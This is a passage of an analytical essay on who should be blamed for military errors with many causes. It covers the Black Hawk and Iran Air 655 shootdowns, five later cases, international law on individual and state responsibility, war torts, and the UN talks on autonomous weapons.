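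| Broken loop in 2003 | Who could have repaired it | Reason to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's cockpit gave no warning of the IFF failure | The people responsible for the aircraft's design | Little, as far as the inquiry reported |
| The battery used worldwide missile criteria | Battalion headquarters | Intelligence on which missiles Iraq had |
| The encrypted IFF mode often failed | The officials in charge of it | Many training exercises |
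| Crews trusted the computer too much | The Army's trainers and senior air defense officers | Reports of close calls in 1991, Hawley's warning and later tests |

The last two rows give the best grounds for blame, specifically for blaming people outside the two crews. The first row gives hardly any. Using the model therefore does not excuse everyone equally, as long as investigators go on to ask these questions. They may not do so if they only want to prevent another accident.

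A broken loop is also not always a fault. The battalion let the battery operate without its communications equipment because soldiers nearby needed protection from missiles, and that may have been a reasonable risk. It is harder to defend letting an isolated battery fire in self-defense at anything that met such broad criteria. Judging these decisions requires a view about which risks are acceptable in war, which a diagram of control loops cannot provide.

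Sometimes nobody had the duty to repair a loop. Investigators then have to look one level up for whoever should have assigned that duty. In an armed force, they eventually reach the top, where they may find a general who had the power to assign it but no reason to know that this was needed. Blaming that general would repeat the mistake of Thompson's hierarchical model. In that case, the duty may belong only to the organization, if it belongs to anyone.

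In the bus case, the loop broke between the designer's warning about modified vehicles and the trials, which did not include rebuilt buses. Whoever approved the test plan could have added them, and is to blame for not doing so if the army had asked for the plan to match the manual. If nobody had the job of matching the two, investigators should examine the people who divided up the work, and find out whether earlier trials had already shown them that warnings in manuals tended to be overlooked.

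## How militaries have assigned blame for lethal errors with many causes

Armed forces usually investigate their own lethal mistakes, decide whom to punish and announce the result. Seven cases between 1988 and 2024 show what they do when a mistake has many causes. In all seven, people decided to fire, so none was an attack by an autonomous weapon, but the work was divided among many people, as in the bus case.

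Seven cases are too few to establish how often anything happens. Five are American, and in most of them the force that made the mistake also ran the main investigation. The seven are also among the best known, and obscure cases may get less scrutiny. When American troops mistakenly killed one of their own soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, Army investigators cleared the officers involved without resolving conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire. GAO, the office that investigates for the US Congress, found serious flaws in that work (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1995).

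### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather. All 26 people on board died, 15 of them Americans and the others British, French, Turkish and Kurdish. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) is the fullest public account of the mistakes and the punishments.

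The fighters were supposed to enter the zone before any other aircraft and check it for enemies. According to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, the helicopters had entered about an hour earlier under an official exception that nobody had explained to the fighter pilots. The helicopters and fighters were on different radio frequencies, and the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and that they urgently needed to talk to the fighters. The helicopters got new radios only after the accident.

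The fighters sent electronic queries but received no steady friendly reply. The helicopters were transmitting a code meant for Turkish airspace, as other Black Hawk crews routinely did in the zone because nobody had told them it was wrong. Nobody has fully explained the missing reply. The president of the accident board blamed the code, but GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that, with the settings the pilots described, the fighters should have received a reply whichever code the helicopters used.

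An American radar plane was controlling the air traffic, and its crew knew the helicopters were in the zone. The fighter pilots twice reported an unknown aircraft to the crew. The first time, the crew answered that they had no radar contact there. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly.

Each pilot then flew past to look, the lead pilot for three or four seconds and the wingman for two or three, but they were probably too far away to see the markings. Their training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without extra fuel tanks. These two carried the tanks, which made them look like the Hind helicopters Iraq used. The lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm that they were Hinds. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that there were two helicopters. Neither pilot contacted the officer aboard the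 radar plane who could have stopped the attack, though their orders required them to.

The operation's commander thought the pilots had hurried because two rival F-16s were due ten to fifteen minutes later and might have taken the credit. The mission director told the GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught the helicopters inside the zone. Leveson and colleagues cite an official's count of more than 130 mistakes.

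### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire himself. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, explains the shootdown by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, describes four stages:

1. Planners write rules for the worst case, with many safeguards that depend on one another.
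2. Units follow the rules, and find that on ordinary days many of them are unnecessary.
3. Each unit develops habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, so the habits become normal, and other units may never hear of them.
4. A rare situation makes the units depend on one another. Each assumes that the others are following the written rules, although it no longer does so itself, and the safeguards fail together.

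Bisbey adds that the usual response is to write more rules, which starts the process again. After the shootdown, one Air Force team alone made about 140 recommendations.

The helicopter crews' use of the Turkish code everywhere fits this account well. It caused them no trouble because they rarely had to deal with fighters. Each habit made sense within the unit that had it. Snook therefore concludes that people behaved as theory predicts, and that the shootdown was a normal accident in a highly reliable organization.

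Snook's explanation fits the fighter pilots' haste less well, because senior officers had noticed the drift in flight discipline and tried to stop it. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations then reminded the fighter pilots that they had to report to the officer aboard the radar plane. Some weeks before that, the air command had held a safety meeting about poor flight discipline. A special Air Force task force with more than 120 members gave a simpler explanation, blaming two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the radar crew and one by the pilots.

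In the bus case, all seven people followed the rules, but the rules had a gap. When practice has drifted from the written rules, however, investigators can usually find a rule that somebody broke. That makes it easier to bring a charge, but also easier for the accused to answer that everyone broke it.

### One court-martial and no convictions

The Air Force split its investigation of 14 officers between two commands. One examined the radar crew and related officers, took new testimony and flew on a radar plane. The other examined the two pilots and five officials of the operation. Its inquiry officer, who commanded the pilots' wing, took no new testimony and relied on the accident board's interviews.

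The wing commander nevertheless charged the wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The other command charged five officers with dereliction of duty only. It court-martialed one of them, Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the radar plane's controllers. The Seattle Times' *Young Captain Is Left \`Holding The Baggage' For Iraq Air Disaster* (1995) describes Wang, aged 28 and awaiting trial, as expecting people to think that he alone was responsible for the catastrophe.

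Wang faced up to nine months in prison on three counts of dereliction. Prosecutors argued that the crew should have known from symbols on the radar screens that the helicopters were not hostile. Wang testified that the crew had seen only brown dots, which did not show whether an aircraft was friendly, and that the pilots had decided to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Officer Acquitted in Downing of 2 Copters* (1995), ten officers acquitted Wang in less than five hours. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* reports that Wang's lawyer had argued that the captain was a scapegoat for a failure of the whole air traffic control system.

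The decisions not to prosecute the others show how people can escape blame when an error has many causes. The officer who investigated the radar crew advised against homicide charges because the pilots' mistake was "an independent, unforeseeable, intervening act", although preventing such mistakes is part of a radar crew's job. A military judge recommended dropping the charges against May because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before May answered, and so relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters.

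The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, never faced trial. Time reports that the Air Force gave Wickson immunity and used his testimony against May. GAO describes a narrower immunity, under which prosecutors could still have charged Wickson on other evidence, but they did not. The Army also took no action against the operation's chief of staff, who was new and unfamiliar with air operations and had relied on experienced colonels. Each decision had a reason, but most of the reasons were grounds for blaming someone else, and no court convicted anyone.

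The other punishments were administrative. GAO's summary counts ten officers who received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, while its detailed account lists nine such letters and a squadron commander who retired. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded the whole operation, received an admonition and moved to a post without a command.

Families and members of Congress were not satisfied. In August 1995, six days after a House hearing, the Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, put critical evaluations in the files of seven officers, including Pilkington and another brigadier general. He also barred the two pilots from flying, and three of the radar crew from controlling aircraft, for at least three years. Some of the seven had received promotions, awards or good postings since the shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force Chief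 Defends Way Iraq Incident Handled* (1995). Fogleman held that they had failed to meet Air Force standards but had committed no crime. The Air Force's top lawyer denied that public anger had driven the decision, but David Brahms, a retired Marine general and lawyer, thought it had.

The government also paid $100,000 to the survivors of each foreign victim, which GAO's *Blackhawk Incident Legal Questions* (1996) describes as a discretionary gesture of regret. American families received ordinary military death benefits, in some cases as little as $10,000, according to Bass's *Prepared Statement*.

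### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The decision to fire came seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner.

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 because of a military signal that the ship received once, possibly from another aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule crossed a time zone, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. A petty officer then reported, more and more loudly, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The captain's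 adviser on air defense, a lieutenant commander, passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The large displays the captain used could not show altitude in real time.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how the finding became more lenient as it went up the chain of command. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and issued the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the false report probably was not decisive. He recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because such letters are meant to be private, and concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable and that Iran bore the principal responsibility. The defense secretary agreed to withdraw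 it. The Navy disciplined no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

Crowe had a stake in the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that his first public account was wrong about the airliner's speed, altitude and course. The conclusion about the captain is still defensible, because the captain had under a minute for the final decision and every report pointed to an attack. It is harder to accept that the adviser, who could have read the altitude at a glance, did not deserve even a private letter.

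President Reagan soon offered the families payments as a humanitarian gesture. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed.

### Five later cases

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that there had been three failures: the CIA had used a poor method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency; databases of sites to avoid still had the embassy at its old address; and no later review caught either mistake. The CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and disciplined six other employees, including a senior official.

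In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. The coordinates they had for a Taliban-held building led them to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. Central Command found that some of those involved had unintentionally broken the law of war. It gave 16 service members, including a general, administrative punishments such as reprimands and removal from command. Doctors Without Borders had asked for an independent international investigation, which never took place.

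Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation, but had left its airspace open. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that a missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The crew failed to reach its command center and fired without permission. In 2023 a military court sentenced the commander of the missile system to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. An association of victims' families rejected the trial, saying it was a way to protect senior commanders.

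In August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours. The crew mistook him for a bomber and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished no one.

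On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza one after another, killing seven aid workers. The charity had cleared its route with the Israeli military, but the details had not reached the people directing the drones, who thought they had seen a gunman. The military's inquiry also found that the attacks on the second and third cars broke military procedures. Within four days, the military dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three commanders, the most senior of whom was a major general.

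### The seven cases compared

| Case | Deaths | Main causes according to investigators | Sanctions | What the organization or state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Wrong identification, false report of a descent, stress of combat | None, after the defense secretary withdrew a letter to a lieutenant commander | Paid $61.8 million for 248 of the dead; planned better displays |
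| Black Hawks, 1994 | 26 | Unclear guidance, poor coordination, mistakes by the radar crew and pilots | Administrative, up to brigadier general; one captain acquitted at court-martial | Paid foreign families $100,000 per victim; made hundreds of changes |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | 3 | Poor method of locating the target, old databases, weak reviews | Administrative, for seven CIA employees, including one dismissal | Apologized; paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for damage to the embassy |
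| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Hurried departure, failed equipment, wrong identification | Administrative, for 16 service members, including a general | Apologized; paid $6,000 per death; set aside $5.7 million for rebuilding |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Misaligned radar, lost contact with command, firing without permission | Criminal, with prison terms for ten people | Denied it for three days, then apologized; offered $150,000 per victim |
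| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias, poor communication | None | Apologized; offered payments; planned new measures to protect civilians |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Lost information, wrong identification, broken procedures | Administrative, up to major general, including two dismissals | Apologized; changed coordination with aid groups |

Investigators found several causes in every case, but they did not always blame the organization. They clearly described a systemic failure in the Black Hawks, embassy, Kunduz and Kabul cases. Iran and Israel put most of the blame on individuals who had broken procedures. The Americans blamed the downing of Iran Air 655 on the pressure of combat and on Iran.

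The seven mistakes killed 554 people. Ten people went to prison or received prison sentences, all in Iran. Two cases ended without any sanction and four with administrative sanctions, which extended to generals in three of the four. Administrative sanctions can be serious. The *Los Angeles Times* called Fogleman's measures career-ending, and Defense Secretary William Perry, counting damaged careers, insisted that "many officers" had been held accountable for the Black Hawk shootdown. Kaye Mounsey, whose husband died in one of the helicopters, wanted those responsible to go to prison and thought that "not one person" had been held accountable.

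Payments are a poor guide to how much blame an organization accepts. Nonprofit Quarterly's *U.S. Pays Pittance to Families of Victims* (2016) reports that the Kunduz families received $6,000 for each death and the 27 wounded survivors received $3,000 each, a total of $333,000. Four of the foreign families in the Black Hawk case together received more. The difference cannot reflect fault, since Central Command had admitted breaking the law of war at Kunduz. It probably depends more on whose citizens died and how closely the payments follow local custom.

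Reforms are easier to connect to the causes. Within a day of the shootdown over Iraq, commanders began listing helicopter flights in the fighters' daily orders, which closed one of the gaps. But reforms can lapse. The Pentagon expanded its work on civilian harm after the Kabul strike, then cut much of it before the Minab strike.

### Whether many causes make punishment unfair

On one view, such findings are accurate, and punishing individuals for a failure of the whole system would be unjust. The case of the Black Hawk crews supports this view well. If the helicopter pilots had survived, a prosecutor could have charged them with using the wrong code, but their colleagues all did the same and nobody had corrected them. Punishing them would have meant singling out a few people from a whole unit because they were unlucky.

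Wang's case is less clear. The radar crew had information that would have saved 26 lives, and it was their job to pass it on. But the fighter pilots had skipped a required call and looked at the helicopters for only a few seconds, while others had left the helicopters with incompatible radios and had not told the fighter pilots about the exception. Convicting Wang alone would have suggested that the captain was far more at fault than anyone else, which the evidence does not support. This objection would not apply if others at fault had also been tried.

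What must be proved depends on the sanction. Convicting Wang of killing 26 people would require showing that the captain's failure caused the deaths, despite the part others played. A dereliction charge concerns only whether Wang did the job properly. Just Security suggests the same charge for the Minab strike because it requires no proof of intent. A reprimand or transfer requires even less, and several people can fairly receive one without anyone determining how much of the disaster each caused. The presence of many causes is therefore a better reason to avoid homicide charges than to avoid all sanctions.

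Some officers accept responsibility for errors that had many causes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls authorizing fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the targets were enemy fighters. The fire wounded two American Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that it had been "my decision and my responsibility". That seems admirable, but it does not mean the Army should have punished Ramos, who had checked several sources and had good reason to believe them.

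### Whether systemic findings protect senior people

A less charitable view is that a finding of "many causes" suits those at the top, who approve the rules, staffing and equipment, because nobody in particular has to answer for a failure of the system. The withdrawn letter over Iran Air 655 is consistent with this view, as is the Pentagon's refusal to let GAO interview the officers who had decided on charges in the Black Hawk case. The Pentagon argued that such interviews would endanger the independence of military justice. GAO found no evidence of improper influence on those officers, but could not rule it out without the interviews.

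The suspicion does not fit all the evidence. The board's report on the Black Hawks began its chain of events with unclear guidance from headquarters, and its omissions mostly favoured the fighter pilots. It did not discuss their duty to call the officer aboard the radar plane, and it repeated a false statement that this officer had no authority to stop them. Two brigadier generals received letters, and Israel reprimanded a major general. In the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, hardly anyone wanted to punish the crew, and nobody very senior was needed to let them off.

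Blaming individuals can protect senior people just as well as a systemic finding can. Iran imposed by far the harshest punishments in the seven cases, on a missile crew and officers connected with it, but the decision to leave the airspace open belonged to people above them. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that Iran's senior officials were responsible for the conditions that made the shootdown possible. A systemic finding would have done little to shield those officials, because it would have drawn attention to the open airspace.

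As with the Patriot shootdowns, it matters more whether investigators ask who could have changed each condition and had reason to. A British review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft did this, and named individuals as well as organizational failures. Six months before the Black Hawk shootdown, somebody received the helicopter pilots' complaint about radar locks and radios. If that person could have obtained new radios or told the fighters to switch to a mode the helicopter pilots could hear, ignoring the complaint was a personal failure, even though it was one of 130 mistakes.

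Asking the same question can also clear a senior officer of part of the blame. Pilkington had worried that nobody on the operation's staff could supervise the F-15 pilots, and asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot. The commander of the 17th Air Force refused, saying that none could be spared, though one joined the staff after the shootdown. The commander also decided whether Pilkington and the fighter pilots should face a court-martial. Even if the commander acted fairly, an outsider should have made that decision, because one of the questions was whether refusing Pilkington's request had been a mistake.

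## Individual guilt and state responsibility in international law since Nuremberg

An armed force that investigates its own mistake also chooses the standard for judging the people involved. International law provides outside standards, under which a person can be guilty of a war crime and a state responsible for the same attack. The law has treated these as separate questions since the trials after the Second World War.

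### "By men, not by abstract entities"

At Nuremberg, defense lawyers argued that international law binds only states, and that a state's sovereignty protects the people who carry out its acts. The tribunal answered in its 1946 judgment that international crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and that only punishing those men could enforce the law. It held that individuals have international duties that override their duty to obey their own state. Under the tribunal's Charter, high office gave no protection, and a superior's orders could at most reduce a sentence.

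The Nuremberg tribunal's statement that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities" was part of an argument about enforcement, although taken alone it seems to deny that an organization can be guilty of anything. Nobody can imprison a state, so if officials could escape punishment by blaming the state, nobody would suffer for breaking the law. The judges therefore refused to let the defendants shift all the blame to Germany. They did not have to decide whether Germany was responsible as well.

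Article 9 of the Nuremberg Charter also allowed the tribunal to declare a group criminal while trying one of its members. Under Article 10, national courts could then try other people for belonging to the group, and the accused could not dispute that it was criminal. Prosecutors named six groups, and the judges declared three criminal: the SS, the Gestapo together with the SD (the SS intelligence service), and the leadership corps of the Nazi Party.

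The judges feared that this procedure could cause great injustice, so they limited it. A criminal organization had to be a group bound together for a common purpose and formed or used to commit crimes under the Charter. Its members were guilty only if they had joined or stayed knowing of those crimes, or had taken part in them. The limits also protected people the state had drafted, unless they had committed crimes themselves.

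The Nuremberg judges refused to declare the General Staff and High Command a criminal organization. They regarded it as about 130 officers who happened to hold the top posts at various times, and whose staff work was much like that of other countries' forces. They recommended trying the guilty ones individually. The ruling is little evidence of whether an army is a group agent, because the prosecutors had charged a list of office-holders rather than the armed forces as a whole. The declarations that other organizations were criminal made it legally easier to convict their members, but imposed no penalty on the organizations themselves, which the Allies had already dissolved.

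### How a person becomes guilty of a war crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows the court to try only individual people. France had proposed including companies and other legal persons, but the delegates could not agree, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable.

Articles 25 and 28 of the Statute set out the main ways to become guilty. None of them applies to the bus case.

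| Route to guilt | What it requires | Why it fails in the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Committing a crime alone, with others or through someone else | The person carries out or controls the crime with the necessary intent | The commander and operator meant to destroy a military truck |
| Ordering or inducing a crime | Somebody commits or attempts the crime | The order was to attack military trucks, which is lawful |
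| Helping with a crime, for instance by supplying the means | The helper acts for the purpose of making the crime easier | The designer and the procurement official had no such purpose |
| Contributing to a crime by a group | The group has a common purpose that is criminal | The army's purpose was lawful |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates commit a crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | The operator committed no crime, and a munition is not a subordinate |

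The main obstacle to convicting individuals is the requirement of a guilty mind, not the division of work among many people. The ICC treats people as joint perpetrators if each makes an essential contribution to a common plan and could have frustrated the crime by withholding it. This resembles the case of the two officers with their keys, and four of the seven people in the bus case had a veto of this kind. If those four had agreed to attack a bus, the court could have convicted them all.

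Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people are criminally responsible only if they act with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. They intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read this to require near certainty, which excludes people who merely take a risk.

The officials who approved the army's error limit knew more than the commander did, because some wrong targets were nearly certain across three hundred launches. But the crime of attacking civilian objects requires someone to direct an attack at such an object, and the Statute, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, ties intent to a specific attack. The officials had a forecast about many attacks and meant each one to hit a truck. Another war crime, launching an attack in the knowledge that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians,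 fits a forecast better. Ten dead civilians for 98 destroyed trucks would probably not count as clearly excessive, though 125 dead for 75 trucks might. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the court to treat a hundred launches as a single attack.

Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault than the ICC requires. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The commander in the bus case would not be guilty even under that standard, because three days of surveillance had shown only military traffic.

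Command responsibility under Article 28 extends to military commanders who "should have known" that subordinates were committing crimes or about to commit them. Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike describes a stricter test, that a commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. The looser test for military commanders would not help a prosecutor much, because it still requires a crime by subordinates. If the subordinates made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to know about, even if the commander knew the intelligence was old.

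National law can cover more conduct, with charges such as negligent homicide or the dereliction charge that Captain Wang faced after the Black Hawk shootdown. But in the bus case, each of the seven met the standard their job required.

### How a state becomes responsible

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles attribute to a state whatever its organs do in their official capacity, even when a soldier exceeds or disobeys orders.

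An older and broader rule applies to armed forces. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts" of the members of its armed forces. A party that violates the law of war must pay compensation where the case demands it. In 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, relied on this rule to hold Uganda responsible for what its troops had done in Congo. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

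An individual and a state can both be responsible for the same crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states, nor do the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility affect that of individuals. After the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Bosnian Serb officers of genocide or of aiding it, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. The court ordered no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia could have stopped the killing, and it treated the finding as sufficient redress.

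### Why the Commission dropped crimes of state

For more than twenty years from 1976, the Commission's draft went further. Its Article 19 would have made wrongs such as aggression, slavery, genocide and massive pollution of the seas "international crimes" of the state itself.

The Commission set the article aside in 1998, after objections from several governments. James Crawford, who was in charge of the draft, pointed out that it used the word "crime" without the elements of criminal law. It did not define the offences properly or provide for an investigator, a fair trial, a penalty or a way for a guilty state to clear its record. Some critics feared that punishing a state would mean punishing its whole population. The final articles refer instead to serious breaches of the most basic norms. Other states must not recognize the results of such a breach and must cooperate to end it, but the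 state that committed it faces no punishment. The Commission also declined to provide for punitive damages.

States have therefore decided, more or less deliberately, that holding a state responsible should not express guilt as a conviction does. Crawford's reasons were mostly practical. He found that states had built none of the necessary institutions, but this does not show that a state cannot deserve blame.

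### The bus on the state's side of the law

In the bus case, the commander, operator, lawyer, procurement official and tester all acted for the army, so their conduct is easy to attribute to the state. If the designer and the labeller worked for private firms, the state would not normally be responsible for what they did, but it would be responsible for its own choice to buy and launch what they had made.

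It is harder to say whether the state also broke the law, because lawyers disagree about honest mistakes. On one view, which Just Security takes as its starting point, the rule against attacking civilian objects applies whatever the attacker believed, so the army broke it when the munition hit the bus. Under American practice, an attacker complies with the rule if it believes reasonably and in good faith that the target is military. On that view, we have to ask whether the army took all feasible precautions.

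The state probably breached its duty to take precautions, which falls on it as well as on the people who plan an attack. The army could have done much more than any one of the seven. Its manual included a warning about modified vehicles, but its test plan left them out, and it would have learned of the rebuilt buses by asking people in the region for a few days. State responsibility does not require identifying the person who should have put these facts together. It can therefore hold where criminal liability fails, because a state's breach can consist of several people's innocent omissions.

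In 2004, a commission that Ethiopia and Eritrea set up after their war of 1998 to 2000 decided a rather similar case. Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele had struck a residential area and a school, killing 53 civilians. The commission did not find that Eritrea had aimed at the civilians, and thought it possible that two aircraft's computers held the same wrong target data. It still held Eritrea liable for a lack of "essential care", without naming a guilty pilot or programmer.

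If no reasonable test would have revealed the munition's error, whether the state is responsible depends on which view of honest mistakes is right. On the American view, the state might not have breached any obligation, in which case it would owe the families nothing.

### The weapon's maker

People who supply weapons can be war criminals. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced to death the owner and the manager of a firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because it found that they knew what the gas was for. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales. In the bus case, the designer knew that the munition might hit a modified vehicle but did not intend to help anyone commit a crime, and no one committed one.

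Civil claims are not much more likely to succeed. Interviewed in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro said that the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse". In the bus case even the army would struggle to sue, because the munition met its requirement.

Two American cases show the obstacles the families would face. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers the government did not know about. The designer's note in the manual would therefore help the company in court, although it is also the best evidence against the army. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of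 passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's air defense system. An appeals court dismissed both claims because American law bars suits over combat in wartime.

### Whether state responsibility is enough

When no individual can be held responsible, state responsibility can fill the gap only if somebody is able to bring a claim against the state. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. In 2012 it also ruled that Italian courts could not award damages against Germany for Nazi crimes, confirming that states are immune from suits in foreign courts over what their armed forces did in war.

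Victims therefore depend on governments, which sue when it serves their own interests. Iran took the United States to the ICJ over Flight 655, and the case ended in the 1996 settlement. The families of the bus passengers might have no government to act for them, for instance if the army was fighting rebels in its own country.

A state may also pay compensation without admitting guilt. The United States paid for Flight 655 without accepting legal liability, and a finance ministry can pay without anyone in the army learning why. The Commission's articles, however, require a state to give satisfaction for any injury that money cannot make good, which can mean admitting the breach, expressing regret or apologizing formally. This may matter more than a larger payment to relatives who want to know who decided and why, but a state that has not lost a case can decline to give it.

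### Crootof's war torts

In the 2016 article *War Torts*, the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon may seriously violate the law of war even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Convicting someone would then be unfair, and stretching the definition of war crimes to allow it would weaken criminal law. Crootof proposes that states instead be liable for these violations, called war torts, preferably without proof of fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Crootof compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when modern tort law developed because older law dealt badly with injuries caused by machines. A later article by Crootof extends the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

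This would help the families on the bus, who would no longer have to show which precaution was feasible. It would also affect what armies buy. Suppose each wrong target costs the army $3 million in compensation. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, three hundred launches produce 4.5 wrong targets. If a video link worked one time in five and operators then always stopped the attack, it would prevent 0.9 of them and save $2.7 million, so the army should be willing to pay up to $9,000 more per munition for the link.

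The obvious objection to compensation is that a rich army may decide it can afford to pay for the people it kills, and if it pays the same whether or not it broke the law, it has less reason to obey it. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, had already argued that civil liability cannot replace criminal punishment, because it carries little moral stigma and war victims can seldom use it. Others may worry that an enemy would put civilians near its trucks to make attacks expensive.

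These objections count against relying on war torts alone. Prosecutors could still charge anyone who acted with intent, and a tribunal could both set the compensation and publish a finding on whether the state broke the law. The greater difficulty is political, since the states most likely to use autonomous weapons would have to agree to pay for their mistakes.

### Accountability in the UN talks

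The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that there must be accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

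The experts then spent three years on a longer text. A December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals all remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons. Under the draft, states must ensure "individual accountability" and have effective internal means of investigating incidents that may violate the law. The draft therefore keeps both individual and state responsibility, as in existing law, but it doesn't say what follows if a weapon hits a bus even though every individual acted reasonably.

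Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the experts in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. That may be true of individuals, but it is too strong for states, which are responsible for their soldiers' acts even if no one controlled the weapon in flight.

In the final week, states argued about how much the text should demand. It called for weapons to be traceable. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Kingdom objected that the term generally refers to reconstructing a system's data and the logic behind its outputs, not to finding the person to blame. An army with a fully traceable munition could learn that the labelling guide caused the error and still not know whom to hold responsible.

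The chair also removed the December draft's paragraph on manufacturing, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while a weaker word risked diluting existing obligations. In another United Nations transcript, the chair reduces the paragraph on investigations to its essence to avoid interfering in "internal matters". This cut was unfortunate, because effective investigations were what the Black Hawk and Minab cases most needed.

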